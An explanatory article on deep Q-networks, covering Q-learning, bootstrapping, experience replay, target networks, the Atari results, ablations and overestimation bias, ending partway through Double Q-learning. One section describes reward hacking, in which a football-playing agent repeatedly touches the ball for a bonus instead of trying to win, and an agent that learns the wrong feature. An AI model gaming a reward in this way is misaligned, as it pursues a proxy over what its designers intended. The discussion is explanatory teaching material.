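# Deep Q-networks and learned value functions: what made them work, and how their estimates go wrong

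## How an agent learns the value of an action

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that learns by trial and error to predict how much future reward each action will bring. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program called an agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Researchers at Google DeepMind made the method famous in 2015 with an agent that learned to play Atari video games, and most later agents that learn values are variations on it. The network's training is based on Q-learning, a rule Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. In its simplest form, Q-learning needs only a table with one entry for each action in each situation. Much of what makes DQN work or go wrong is easier to understand in this table version.

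### States, rewards and the return

At each time step, the agent is in some state, which describes everything about its situation that is relevant to what happens next. The agent picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. In a maze, the state might be the agent's square, the actions the four directions, and the reward 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else. This setting is called a Markov decision process. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions from what it observes.

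In the maze almost every step earns 0, so the immediate reward is a poor guide to what to do. The quantity that matters is the return, the sum of future rewards with later rewards discounted:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, Murphy (2025) says that discounting keeps the return finite when the task never ends (as long as γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded) and favours reaching a goal sooner. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the task ends at the next step. On that reading, a γ of 0.95 gives the agent a horizon of about 20 steps, or two seconds if each step lasts a tenth of a second.

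A value function predicts the return. The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. An agent with Q-values can choose the action with the highest one. If it had only state values, it would also need to predict where each action leads before choosing.

Murphy works through a corridor of three squares with an exit at each end, where only the bottom exit pays a reward of 1. With a discount factor γ of 0, only the last step down has any value. With γ at 1, going up from the middle square is worth as much as going down, because the agent can turn round later, so the values give it no reason to prefer going down. With γ at 0.9, the downward moves are worth 0.81, 0.9 and 1 as the exit gets closer, while going up from the middle square is worth only 0.73.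 The designer's choice of γ therefore partly determines what counts as good behaviour.

### The Bellman equation and the Q-learning update

Write $Q^*$ for the Q-values under the best possible policy. They satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big]$$

Here R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is the value of the best action available in s′. 𝔼 is the average over possible next states, and γ discounts the result by one step. The equation relates an action's value to the values in the next state, which replaces the sum over an unlimited future. Only the optimal values satisfy it.

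Someone who knows the probability of every transition can solve the equation iteratively. They start with any guesses, use them to compute the right-hand side for every state and action, replace the guesses with the results, and repeat. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ. After ten sweeps, at most 35% of the original error remains when γ = 0.9, but up to 90% can remain when γ = 0.99, so an agent that gives more weight to distant rewards can need many more sweeps.

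Q-learning does without the probabilities. After taking action a in state s, the agent has one observed reward r and one observed next state s′, and it makes a small correction:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), estimates the return using one real reward and the table's current estimate of the next state's value. Subtracting the old Q(s, a) from the target gives the error, and the step size η sets how much of that error the agent corrects at once. If s′ ends the episode, there is no future reward to add, so the target is just r.

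### Two states worked by hand

Suppose state A leads to state B with no reward, and B leads to the end of the episode with a reward of 1. Each state has a single action, so it needs only one estimate, and the maximum over actions is that estimate. Let γ be 0.9 and η be 0.5, and let both estimates start at 0. The true values are 1 for B and 0.9 for A.

On the first pass, the agent leaves A, receives no reward and arrives in B, whose estimate is still 0. The target for A is 0.9 × 0 = 0, so Q(A) stays at 0. The agent then leaves B and receives the reward of 1, so Q(B) moves halfway towards 1, to 0.5. On the second pass, the target for A is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so Q(A) rises to 0.225, and then Q(B) rises to 0.75. On the third pass, the target for A is 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, so Q(A) rises to 0.45. The last column of the table shows a different method, which updates Q(A) only at the end of the episode,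 moving it halfway towards the actual return of 0.9.

| Pass | Q(B) | Q(A) | Q(A) from whole returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.225 | 0.675 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.45 | 0.788 |
| 4 | 0.938 | 0.619 | 0.844 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.890 | 0.899 |

The update for A never touches the reward of 1. It uses the estimate for B, which is itself wrong at the time. Updating one value estimate towards a target that contains another is bootstrapping, and the slow start of Q(A) is its most visible cost. News of the reward travels backwards one state per pass. In a corridor of ten such states, the first would still stand at 0 after nine passes. Updating B before A would carry the news back within a single pass, but an agent that learns only from the latest step meets A first. (DQN's experience replay, which stores past steps and trains on random samples of them, breaks this order.)

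The Monte Carlo method, which learns from whole returns, does better in the table, but this example has no randomness. In a long game with many chance events, the return varies a great deal between episodes, and Murphy notes that Monte Carlo estimates then have very high variance and need many episodes to average out. The method also can't update its estimates until an episode ends. Bootstrapping replaces most of the noisy return with a single learned estimate, which may be wrong. If Q(B) were stuck at 3, Q(A) would settle at 2.7, although no sequence of actions in this example gives a return above 1.

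With a table, such errors wash out in the end. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the estimates converge to the optimal values with probability 1 under four conditions:

- The rewards are bounded.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- The step sizes for each state and action add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number.
- A look-up table holds the values, with a separate entry for each state and action.

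Step sizes of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on satisfy the third condition. Their sum is infinite, so an estimate can move any distance from a bad starting point, and the sum of their squares is finite, so the later steps become small enough for noise to average out. The constant step size of 0.5 in the example breaks this condition, but the estimates still converge because every pass is identical. If B instead gave a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability, Q(B) would keep fluctuating indefinitely.

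Watkins and Dayan acknowledged that trying every action in every state infinitely many times is a strong requirement, but argued that no method could guarantee an optimal policy with less when outcomes involve chance. In their proof, they represent the agent's experience as a deck of cards, one per step, and define an artificial game played by drawing from the deck. The current Q-values are exactly optimal for that game, which increasingly resembles the real environment as the deck grows.

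### From a table to a network

The fourth condition rules out learning from images. A picture of only 10 by 10 pixels, each black or white, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰. No table could hold them all, and no agent could visit each one even once, let alone infinitely often. A table also treats two pictures that differ in one pixel as unrelated, so what the agent learns from one doesn't help it with the other.

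A function approximator replaces the table with a formula that has adjustable weights. In a DQN, the formula is a neural network that takes a picture as input and outputs one predicted Q-value per action. Training uses the same target as before, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the squared difference between target and prediction. Since all predictions depend on the same weights, an update for one state alters the values of others. This lets the network give sensible values for pictures it has never received, but an update can also make the values of other states less accurate.

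In the two-state example, suppose the approximator has only one weight, w, and predicts w for both A and B. On the first pass, the reward at B raises w to 0.5, so Q(A) also rises to 0.5, sooner than in the table. From then on, updating A lowers w, because A's target is only 0.9 times the current prediction, and updating B raises it again. With the step size fixed at 0.5, w eventually alternates between about 0.905 and 0.952 on every pass and never reaches B's true value of 1. A real network has many more weights and can tell A from B, but similar pictures still share much of the computation.

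A's target also depends on the network's weights, w, so each correction moves the target. DQN slows this movement by computing targets with an older copy of the network, called the target network. The convergence proof for tables does not carry over to networks, and in some cases the estimates grow without limit.

### Exploration, and whose value the agent learns

An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value can get stuck on a suboptimal one. Suppose all estimates start at 0, the first action the agent tries gives a reward of 0.3, and an untried action would give 1. The first action now has the highest estimate, so the agent keeps choosing it and never tries the better one. The simplest fix is ε-greedy action selection, in which with probability 1 − ε the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, and with probability ε it takes one at random.

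The ε-greedy rule is crude because it ignores how far apart the estimates are. With two actions and ε at 0.1, the agent takes the apparently worse one 5% of the time, whether the estimates are 5.10 and 4.90 or 9 and 1. Murphy compares it with Boltzmann exploration, which makes the probability of an action depend on its estimate, with a temperature setting that controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 1, Boltzmann exploration would pick the worse action 45% of the time when the estimates are 5.10 and 4.90, and almost never when they are 9 and 1. Designers who use ε-greedy usually lower ε as training goes on.

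Random actions raise a question about what the values describe. The agent sometimes acts at random, so should Q(s, a) include the cost of its future random actions? Q-learning leaves that cost out. Its target takes the maximum over next actions, whatever the agent then does. A close relative, Sarsa, puts the action that the agent really takes next into the target:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

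An agent stands on a ledge where the right move is worth 1 and the wrong move is worth −10. If it chooses between the two ε-greedily with ε = 0.1, it makes the wrong move 5% of the time, so being on the ledge is worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 on average. Sarsa's estimate of this value tends to 0.45. Q-learning's estimate tends to 1, which is correct once the agent stops exploring but far too high while it still explores.

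Sutton and Barto (2018), in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, class Sarsa as on-policy and Q-learning as off-policy. An on-policy method learns the value of the policy that produces the data, while an off-policy method learns about one policy from data produced by another. Off-policy updates may therefore use what Singh et al. call "hypothetical actions". This has a large practical benefit, because the learner can reuse steps it recorded months earlier under a worse policy, or learn from logs of another system's or a person's actions. But the maximum in Q-learning's update then ranges over actions that the data may scarcely contain, and nothing in the log corrects a bad estimate of their values.

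### Learning with and without a model

In reinforcement learning, a model predicts which state will follow an action, and with what reward. Model-based methods learn a model and then plan with it. Model-free methods learn values or a policy from experience without learning to predict the next state. Watkins and Dayan classify Q-learning as model-free because it lets agents learn from the consequences of their actions "without requiring them to build maps of the domains".

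In the two-state example, a model would consist of two facts: A leads to B, and B gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. One pass is enough to record both, and a short calculation then gives 0.9 for A, whereas Q-learning's estimate is still 0.89 after ten passes. The usual argument for models is that model-free methods can need a great many interactions, which is a problem outside a simulator. But the model also has to be learned, and its errors affect every plan. The distinction between the two approaches is not sharp. Watkins and Dayan observed that an agent that remembers its past steps can apply the update to them repeatedly, and that in the limit this amounts to computing the best actions for a model made up of those steps.

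Some agents do not choose actions by comparing Q-values. Policy gradient methods give the policy its own adjustable weights and shift them in the direction that raises the expected return. They need no maximum over actions, which suits a robot arm with a continuous range of movements. Because their estimates of which direction to shift the weights are noisy, many of these methods also learn a value function and compare each outcome with its prediction. A learned value function used to train or check a separate policy is called a critic. Everything above about targets and bootstrapping also applies to critics, and they can be wrong for the same reasons.

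### Three ways a learned value can mislead

The simplest failure is a wrong estimate of the return, as when the network predicts 10 and the agent collects 4. The cause may be a bad estimate passed along by bootstrapping, a lack of data about the action, or the use of the maximum, which tends to select noisy estimates that are too high. If the agent acts on its predictions, we can find the error by comparing predicted with collected returns, but an agent that only learns from records may have no collected return to compare with.

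A value estimate can also be accurate when the reward is badly chosen. In Murphy's example, a football-playing agent gets an extra reward for touching the ball, and may learn to touch it, let go and touch it again instead of trying to win. Its value function could be fully accurate, so comparing predictions with returns would not reveal the problem, and a better learning algorithm would only learn this behaviour sooner. This is called reward hacking, and fixing it requires changing the reward. For bonuses of this sort, one fix is to give each state s a score Φ(s) for how promising it looks, and to set the bonus for moving from s to s′ to γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). These bonuses cancel out around any loop that starts from a state with a score of 0, so touching and releasing the ball gains nothing. This prevents a careless bonus from undermining a good reward, but it does not help when the underlying reward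 omits something the designer cared about.

In the remaining failure, the reward is sound and the estimates are accurate throughout training, but the network has learned to predict value from the wrong feature, so its estimates go wrong when conditions change. Suppose that in every training maze the exit stands beside a green door. A network that predicts high values near green doors will be right every time. If the exit is then moved, the network will still predict high values near the door, and the agent will go there, perhaps as skilfully as before. This differs from other wrong estimates of the return because no check on the old mazes would have exposed it. Murphy distinguishes generalising to new states within one environment from generalising to new environments, and mentions video games that generate each level afresh as a setting that demands the latter. Random levels would help here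 only if some of them separated the exit from the green door. Otherwise, even a thousand new mazes would give the network no reason to prefer one feature to the other.

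## The deep Q-network on 49 Atari games

The idea of replacing Q-learning's table with a neural network long predates DQN. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon learned backgammon by playing against itself, using a small network to predict the value of each position, and reached a superhuman level. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) reports that attempts to repeat this in chess, Go and checkers were less successful. Many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case. Its dice lead players into varied positions, so the learner needs less exploration of its own, and they may also make the value function smoother and therefore easier to fit.

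TD-Gammon's task was also easier because it predicted the values of states, not actions, and learned on-policy, from the games it was playing at the time. Theoretical work in the 1990s showed that value estimates could diverge, growing without limit, when a learner combined Q-learning with a nonlinear approximator such as a neural network, or used off-policy data. Most of the field moved to linear approximators, which predict a value as a weighted sum of features. These have better convergence guarantees, but people have to design the features.

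Martin Riedmiller's neural fitted Q-iteration, from 2005, kept the neural network but made the learning more like ordinary supervised learning. It takes a fixed set of recorded steps, computes a target for each one, trains the network on those targets, then recomputes the targets and repeats. The computation in each round grows with the size of the data set, which is a serious drawback for an agent that learns from millions of video frames.

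### The 2013 agent and the 2015 agent

Two papers describe DQN, and their algorithms differ. The 2013 paper tested an agent on seven games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console that researchers run through an emulator. The agent received the screen image, the score, a signal when the game ended and the set of available actions. It used experience replay but had no separate target network. In the published pseudocode, the network's current weights produce both the prediction and the target.

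To compare games with different scoring, the 2015 paper introduced a human-normalised score, on which random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%:

$$100 \times \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

The last column of this table gives the formula's results for the average scores from 2013. The linear methods in the third column used features that people designed for Atari screens.

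| Game | Random play | Better of two linear methods | DQN (2013) | Human | DQN, human-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
| Q\*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

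DQN beat both linear methods on every game. Its one loss was on Space Invaders, to an evolutionary method that used a hand-built object detector and was scored only on its best episode. Mnih and colleagues reported that they "did not experience any divergence issues" in any of their experiments, which was surprising given the theory and because they used no target network.

In 2015, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues extended the test to 49 games in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. They enlarged the network, trained for five times as many frames, and added the target network. They trained a separate network from scratch for each game, but used the same architecture, algorithm and settings throughout. They had chosen the settings by an informal search on five of the games.

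### From the screen to one value per action

An Atari frame is 210 by 160 pixels in up to 128 colours, and the console produces 60 a second. Some games draw certain objects only on even frames and other objects only on odd frames, so a single frame can be missing a missile or an enemy. For each pixel, the 2015 agent takes the higher value from the current frame and the one before, which restores the missing objects. It then keeps only the brightness and shrinks the picture to 84 by 84 pixels.

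A single picture still can't show which way a ball is moving. In principle, the agent's state should be the whole history of screens and actions, because the agent can't see the emulator's internal state. DQN approximates that history with the last four processed pictures, stacked into one input of 84 × 84 × 4 numbers. The agent picks an action only on every fourth frame and repeats it in between, so the stack covers about a fifth of a second. That is enough to work out speed and direction, but the input has no information about an object that left the screen ten seconds ago.

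The input passes through three convolutional layers, each of which slides a set of small filters across the image, so a filter that responds to a ball in one corner also responds to it in another. The first layer has 32 filters of 8 by 8 pixels and moves them four pixels at a time. The second has 64 filters of 4 by 4, and the third has 64 filters of 3 by 3. The next layer has 512 units, each connected to every output of the third convolutional layer. The final layer has one output for each valid action, and the number of valid actions ranges from 4 to 18 depending on the game. With 18 actions, the network has about 1.7 million weights, compared with about 0.7 million for the 2013 network.

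Earlier designs fed the action into the network along with the state, so finding the best of 18 actions took 18 passes. The deep Q-network has one output per action, so it computes all the Q-values in a single pass. This design only works when the actions form a short list, so it does not suit continuous movements.

### Playing, storing and replaying

During training the agent plays ε-greedily. ε falls linearly from 1, which is entirely random play, to 0.1 over the first million frames, then stays there. After each step the agent stores the action, the reward, and the stacked pictures from before and after the action in a replay memory, which holds up to the most recent million frames.

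The paper gives the length of training as 50 million frames, or about 38 days of play. At 60 frames a second, 50 million frames would last less than 10 days, so the two figures agree only if the paper is counting the agent's steps, each of which covers four frames of the game. Counted the same way, the memory holds the last 18 hours or so of play, or 2% of the training run.

To learn, the agent draws a minibatch of 32 stored steps at random and adjusts the network's weights to reduce its average error on them. The table learner of the previous section instead trained on steps in the order they happened. Mnih and colleagues give two reasons why training in order destabilises a network.

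First, consecutive samples are correlated. Thirty-two consecutive steps cover about two seconds of one game, and the picture barely changes in that time. If the network trains on two seconds of Pong in which the ball is in the top corner, every correction pushes the shared weights towards values that suit that position, and predictions for when the ball is elsewhere drift. Thirty-two steps drawn at random from 18 hours of play include many different situations, so their average correction is closer to the average over the whole memory.

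The training data also shift with the policy. In the paper's example, if moving left has the highest estimated value, new samples come mostly from the left. A small change in the values can then make moving right look best, and new samples suddenly come mostly from the right. The researchers warn that this feedback loop can trap the network in a poor solution or make it diverge. A replay memory mixes steps from many past policies, so its contents change slowly even when the policy changes abruptly.

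Replay also uses data more efficiently, because the agent can learn from each step more than once. If the agent made one update per step, as in the published pseudocode, it would draw each stored step 32 times on average before overwriting it. Replay requires an off-policy learner, because the stored steps come from older versions of the policy. Sarsa would learn the value of behaviour the agent has since abandoned, whereas Q-learning's target does not depend on what the old policy did next. Mnih and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their version, which draws every stored step with equal probability and so replays rare, informative steps no more often than dull ones.

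### One update in numbers

Suppose one of the 32 steps comes from a game with four actions. The agent moved left and scored 7 points. During training, DQN cuts every positive reward to 1, so r = 1. The discount factor γ is 0.99. For the next state, the target network, which is an older copy of the network, predicts 2.6 for moving left and 2.0, 1.9 and 2.2 for the other actions. The highest is 2.6, so the target is

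$$y = 1 + 0.99 \times 2.6 = 3.574$$

The current network predicts 2.9 for moving left in the state where the agent took that action, so the error is 3.574 − 2.9 = 0.674. Gradient descent changes each weight slightly to bring the prediction closer to 3.574, by an amount proportional to the error. The outputs for the other three actions have no target in this step because the agent did not try them, but they still change because they share most of their weights with the output for moving left. If the game had ended at this step, the target would be just the reward of 1. During training, DQN treats the loss of a life as the end of an episode, so the target for a step that loses a life also leaves out future rewards.

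Had the current network predicted 1.2 instead of 2.9, the error would have been 2.374. DQN limits the error to the range from −1 to 1, so the update would use 1. Without this limit, one badly wrong prediction could change the weights more than many ordinary ones combined, and this would affect the predictions for every state that shares those weights. The loss function is therefore a squared error for small errors and an absolute error for large ones. The limit applies to the error that drives the weight change. Capping the loss itself would be a mistake, because its slope would be zero above the cap and the network would learn nothing from its worst predictions.

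### Why the targets come from an older copy

In supervised learning, the correct answer for an example stays fixed while the network learns, but in Q-learning with shared weights, each correction also moves the target, as the two-state example showed. The next state usually looks much like the current one, so an update that raises the prediction for the current state tends to raise the prediction for the next state too, and the target moves away as the network approaches it.

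Suppose, for example, that the network describes each state by two features and predicts the value of moving left as a weighted sum of them. The current state has features (1, 2) and the next state has (1, 1.8). With weights of −0.1 and 1.5, the predictions are 2.9 and 2.6, as in the update above. One gradient step with a learning rate (the step size) of 0.01 raises the current state's prediction by 0.034. It also raises the next state's prediction by 0.031, because the features overlap. If the same weights also produced the target, the target would rise by 0.031 too, and the gap between the current state's prediction and its target would shrink by only 0.003 instead of 0.034.

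If the next state's features were (1, 2.2), the target would rise faster than the prediction. Repeating the update on this one step would widen the gap by about 0.35% each time, so after 1,000 updates it would be roughly 32 times as wide if nothing limited the error.

DQN computes its targets with a target network, a copy of the main network whose weights stay fixed for C updates. It then replaces the copy with the current network. In the example, if the copy stays fixed for 1,000 updates, the prediction has time to reach the target. Replacing the copy then opens a new gap only 7% wider than the original. The estimates would still diverge eventually, so the target network slows this kind of divergence without removing its cause. Training on steps that begin in the next state can stop it, because those steps pull that state's value towards a target of its own. Drawing steps at random from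 a large memory makes it likely that DQN will train on them. Mnih and colleagues claimed only that the delay makes divergence or oscillation "much more unlikely".

The delay also slows learning. In the corridor of the previous section, the effect of a reward moved back one state per pass. With a target network and a table, it moves back one state per copy, however many updates the agent makes in between, so in a corridor of ten states the first state's estimate cannot change until the ninth copy. A network can do better because it generalises between similar states, but the designer still has to choose a C large enough to keep learning stable and small enough for rewards to reach earlier states' estimates quickly. Neural fitted Q-iteration also holds its targets fixed, but it retrains the network from scratch over hundreds of rounds, which the researchers judged too slow for a network of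 this size.

### What reward clipping costs

Some Atari games award single points and others award thousands. A learning rate that suits the low-scoring games would produce enormous weight changes in the high-scoring ones. During training, DQN sets every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1, so one learning rate works for all 49 games. Since rewards are then at most 1 and γ is 0.99, no return can exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and any prediction above 100 must be wrong.

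Reward clipping prevents the agent from telling a large reward from a small one. Suppose a player has time to hit either three targets worth 10 points each or one worth 400. The clipped rewards are 3 and 1, so a DQN with perfectly accurate values would choose the three small targets and score 30 points. The researchers acknowledged that this could hurt performance, and they tested the agents on the real score. This is a mild case of values being accurate for a badly chosen reward, which they accepted to make learning stable.

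### Results on the 49 games

For the final test, each trained agent played its game 30 times, for up to five minutes each time, with ε at 0.05. The starting conditions varied between episodes. This variation matters because an agent can do well on a deterministic game by memorising one sequence of moves, as some earlier evolutionary agents had done to exploit flaws in Atari games.

DQN outscored the best earlier learning methods on 43 of the 49 games. On 29 games it scored more than 75% of what a professional human games tester had scored, which was the researchers' threshold for a broadly human level. The games it did well on had little in common and included the vertically scrolling shooter River Raid, Boxing and the car-racing game Enduro. (River Raid is a success only against other programs, since DQN stayed below the human threshold there.)

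In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the agent learned to dig a tunnel at one side and send the ball behind the wall, where it clears many bricks by itself. The network's predicted value was about 17 while the agent was clearing the lowest bricks, rose to about 21 when it was close to breaking through, and passed 23 once the ball was behind the wall. In Pong, when the paddle had to move up to meet the approaching ball, the predicted value of "up" stayed high while that of "down" fell to −0.9, close to the −1 for losing the point. The researchers picked these examples, but they do show the network predicting rewards before they arrived.

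Montezuma's Revenge, a game of ladders, keys and traps, is at the other end of the ranking. Papernotes' *Nature DQN*, a secondary summary of the paper, gives DQN a human-normalised score of 0% on it and 2.5% on Private Eye. Mnih and colleagues attributed the failure on Montezuma's Revenge to the need to plan over long stretches of time, and the algorithm's settings suggest two further reasons. The first is exploration. If every reward in the memory is 0, every target is 0.99 times an old prediction, and the values tend to shrink towards 0 for all actions. The agent then has no reason to prefer one action to another and depends on luck to find the first reward. If that reward required exactly 20 correct choices in a row, each among 18 actions, random play would find it about once in 10²⁵ attempts. Real games are more forgiving, but the difficulty grows in the same way. The second reason is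 discounting. At 15 decisions a second, a reward 30 seconds away is 450 steps away, and with γ at 0.99 it counts for about 1% of its value. Later agents made progress on such games mainly by exploring better.

### The limits of the human baseline

The phrase "human-level control" in the paper's title is based on a comparison with one professional tester, who practised each game for around two hours and then played about 20 episodes of up to five minutes. The tester used the same emulator as the agents, without sound, and could not pause, save or reload. These rules make the comparison fair in some respects, but a keen player would practise for far longer than two hours, and DQN had about 38 days of play, over 400 times as much as the tester. After two hours, DQN would still have been choosing almost all its actions at random. The result therefore doesn't show how DQN compares with an expert,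 or how quickly it learns compared with a person.

The normalised score divides by the gap between the tester's score and that of random play, so where the gap is small, a modest lead in points becomes a huge percentage. This can distort an average. In the 2013 results, the mean over the seven games is 143%, which sounds superhuman, but the median is 53%, and Breakout alone accounts for more than half of the total. The 2015 paper avoids this problem by counting the games above a threshold, but the count depends on the threshold chosen, and 75% is a lenient reading of "human-level".

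The random baseline also depends on how often the random player acts. The researchers had it pick a new action ten times a second, because that is about as fast as a person can press the fire button. Using 60 times a second instead made little difference overall. DQN's normalised score changed by more than 5% in only six games, and DQN was far ahead of the tester in all six.

### Switching the parts off

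To find out which parts mattered, Mnih and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that disables components one at a time or together. On five games, they trained agents with and without replay and with and without a separate target network, trying each of the four combinations at three learning rates. Each of the 12 agents per game trained for 10 million frames, a fifth of the length of the main runs. Every 250,000 frames, they tested the agent for 135,000 frames, and they reported the highest average score per episode.

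Disabling either replay or the target network reduced performance. *From Pixels to Actions*, Google Research's own account of the work, identifies replay as critical and reports "a severe deterioration in performance" when it was turned off. A second experiment, again with three learning rates and 10 million frames, kept both components but replaced the convolutional network with a single linear layer, which also reduced performance. The agent therefore needed a network that could build its own features from pixels, in addition to the two stabilising components.

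Testing all four combinations shows how each component performs with and without the other, and trying three learning rates helps guard against the possibility that an agent without replay did worse only because its learning rate was too high. But the researchers had chosen the other settings for the complete agent, and those settings may not have suited the reduced versions.

The ablation is less informative about stability, which was the reason for adding the two devices. Each agent was tested 40 times during training, and the reported score is its best. An agent that played well at 3 million frames and then collapsed would therefore get the same score as one that stayed at that level. A low score doesn't prove divergence either, since an agent whose values stay finite and stable can still play badly if those values are wrong.

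The experiment also does not separate replay's effects from one another. Without replay, the samples are correlated, the data can shift abruptly with the policy, and the agent can use each step only once. Any of these could account for the lower score. *Tutorial*, a set of lecture slides by Silver, one of DQN's creators, describes an agent that needs no replay memory because many copies of it play in parallel and their experience is already varied. This suggests that the network needs varied data, and that replay is one way to supply it. Adding a target network improved scores in the 2015 ablation, but the 2013 agent trained on seven games without a target network and its values did not diverge, so the two papers do not show that deep Q-learning is unstable without one.

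The linear comparison also cannot isolate a cause, because a single linear layer differs from the full network in depth, number of weights and lack of convolution. The published ablations do not test reward clipping, frame skipping or error clipping, although the researchers say that clipping the error made learning more stable.

All of these tests measure how well the agent plays, which depends only on how its Q-values rank the actions in each state. Adding 10 to every Q-value would not change the agent's choices or its score. The 2013 and 2015 papers also tracked the average predicted value over a fixed set of states, and it rose much more smoothly than the score did. The researchers took this as a sign of stable learning, but predictions can rise smoothly and still settle at the wrong values. Later measurements found that DQN's predictions were often well above the returns it collected.

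## Double DQN and the measurement of overestimated values

Long before DQN, researchers knew one reason why Q-learning tends to overestimate values. Its target contains the highest of several noisy estimates, which is too high on average even if each estimate is right on average.

### The bias of a maximum

Suppose two actions are both worth 5, and each estimate is independently 4 or 6 with equal probability. Each estimate is unbiased, but the higher of the two averages 5.5, because it is 4 only when both estimates are 4, which happens a quarter of the time, and is 6 otherwise. Economists call a related effect the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder in an auction has often overestimated what the object is worth.

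Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the size of this overestimation bias. They assumed that m actions in the next state have the same true value, and that the errors in their estimates are independent and spread evenly between −b and b. The Q-learning target is then too high on average by

$$\gamma\, b\, \frac{m-1}{m+1}$$

The fraction can be derived by setting b to 1 and placing m random points on a line from −1 to 1. The points divide the line into m + 1 gaps with the same average length, 2/(m + 1). The highest point lies one gap below 1, so its average position is 1 − 2/(m + 1), or (m − 1)/(m + 1). The maximum is therefore too high by an average of 1/3 with two actions, and by 17/19, or about 0.89, with the 18 actions of a full Atari controller.

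Under this noise model, the formula gives the largest possible average bias. If one action is better than all the others by more than 2b, its estimate is always the highest, and the bias disappears. Thrun and Schwartz expected a bias close to the maximum in navigation, where several movements often lead to almost equally good places, and a smaller one in games with few good moves.

Bootstrapping can make the bias much larger, because an inflated estimate becomes part of the target for the state before it. Suppose every state has 18 equally good actions, and each estimate has a fresh, independent error drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The largest of the 18 errors averages 17/19. With γ at 0.99, the accumulated bias B satisfies B = 0.99 × (B + 17/19), so it settles at about 89, while no return can exceed 100 if rewards are at most 1. This is a stylised worst case, because in a real game some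 actions are clearly better than others, a network's errors for different actions are correlated, training reduces many of the errors, and episodes end.

Much smaller biases can still ruin a policy. On the way to a distant goal with a reward of 1, the correct values rise with every step, but only slightly at first. With γ at 0.9, a state 30 steps from the goal is worth 0.042 and the next one 0.047. If the estimate for the first of these states is too high by more than 0.005, the next state appears to be worth less. Thrun and Schwartz calculated that on a path of 60 steps with five actions, errors of more than 0.0094 in either direction could be expected to make Q-learning fail for any choice of γ, even if all the later values on the path were correct.

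They tested the idea on a simulated robot that had to steer around an obstacle, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision. The most successful of their six function approximators failed completely once γ reached 0.98. That alone is weak evidence, because a high γ also slows learning and the learning curves cover only about 300 episodes. The learned values are stronger evidence, because one network frequently produced values 10 or more above the correct ones in a task where no return could exceed 1.

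### A lower bound that needs no randomness

The 1993 formula depends on independent, evenly spread errors. van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, proved a bound that needs neither assumption. It applies to a state with m ≥ 2 actions under these conditions:

- All actions have the same true optimal value, V.
- The errors in the m estimates add up to exactly zero.
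- The average of the squared errors is C, which is greater than zero.

The highest estimate is then at least

$$V + \sqrt{\frac{C}{m-1}}$$

If the errors add up to zero and are not all zero, at least one is positive, and the maximum is at least as high as that estimate, so there must be some excess. The theorem gives the smallest possible excess. With 18 actions and C = 1/3, which is the average squared size of an error spread evenly between −1 and 1, that minimum is 0.14. The excess is this small only when 17 estimates are too high by 0.14 and the last is too low by 2.4. Such patterns are unusual, so the typical excess is much larger. The bound also falls as the number of actions grows, while the average excess in the random example rises from 0.33 for two actions to 0.89 for 18.

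Since the theorem doesn't depend on where the errors come from, values can be overestimated even in a game without chance events. The researchers illustrated this with ten actions that all had the same true value in each state. For each action, they fitted a polynomial to exact values at a handful of states, leaving out a different pair of neighbouring states each time. Even without noise, the highest of the ten fitted curves lay above the true values almost everywhere. A more flexible polynomial made the overestimation worse because it matched every sampled value but was less accurate between them. A larger network therefore doesn't by itself prevent overestimation.

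### Separating the choice from the evaluation

In 2010, van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning*, had already proposed a remedy for tables. The agent keeps two of them, A and B, and after each step it picks one at random to update. If it picks A, it uses A to choose the best next action and B to evaluate that action:

$$Q_A(s,a) \leftarrow Q_A(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma\, Q_B\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q_A(s',a')\big) - Q_A(s,a)\,\big]$$

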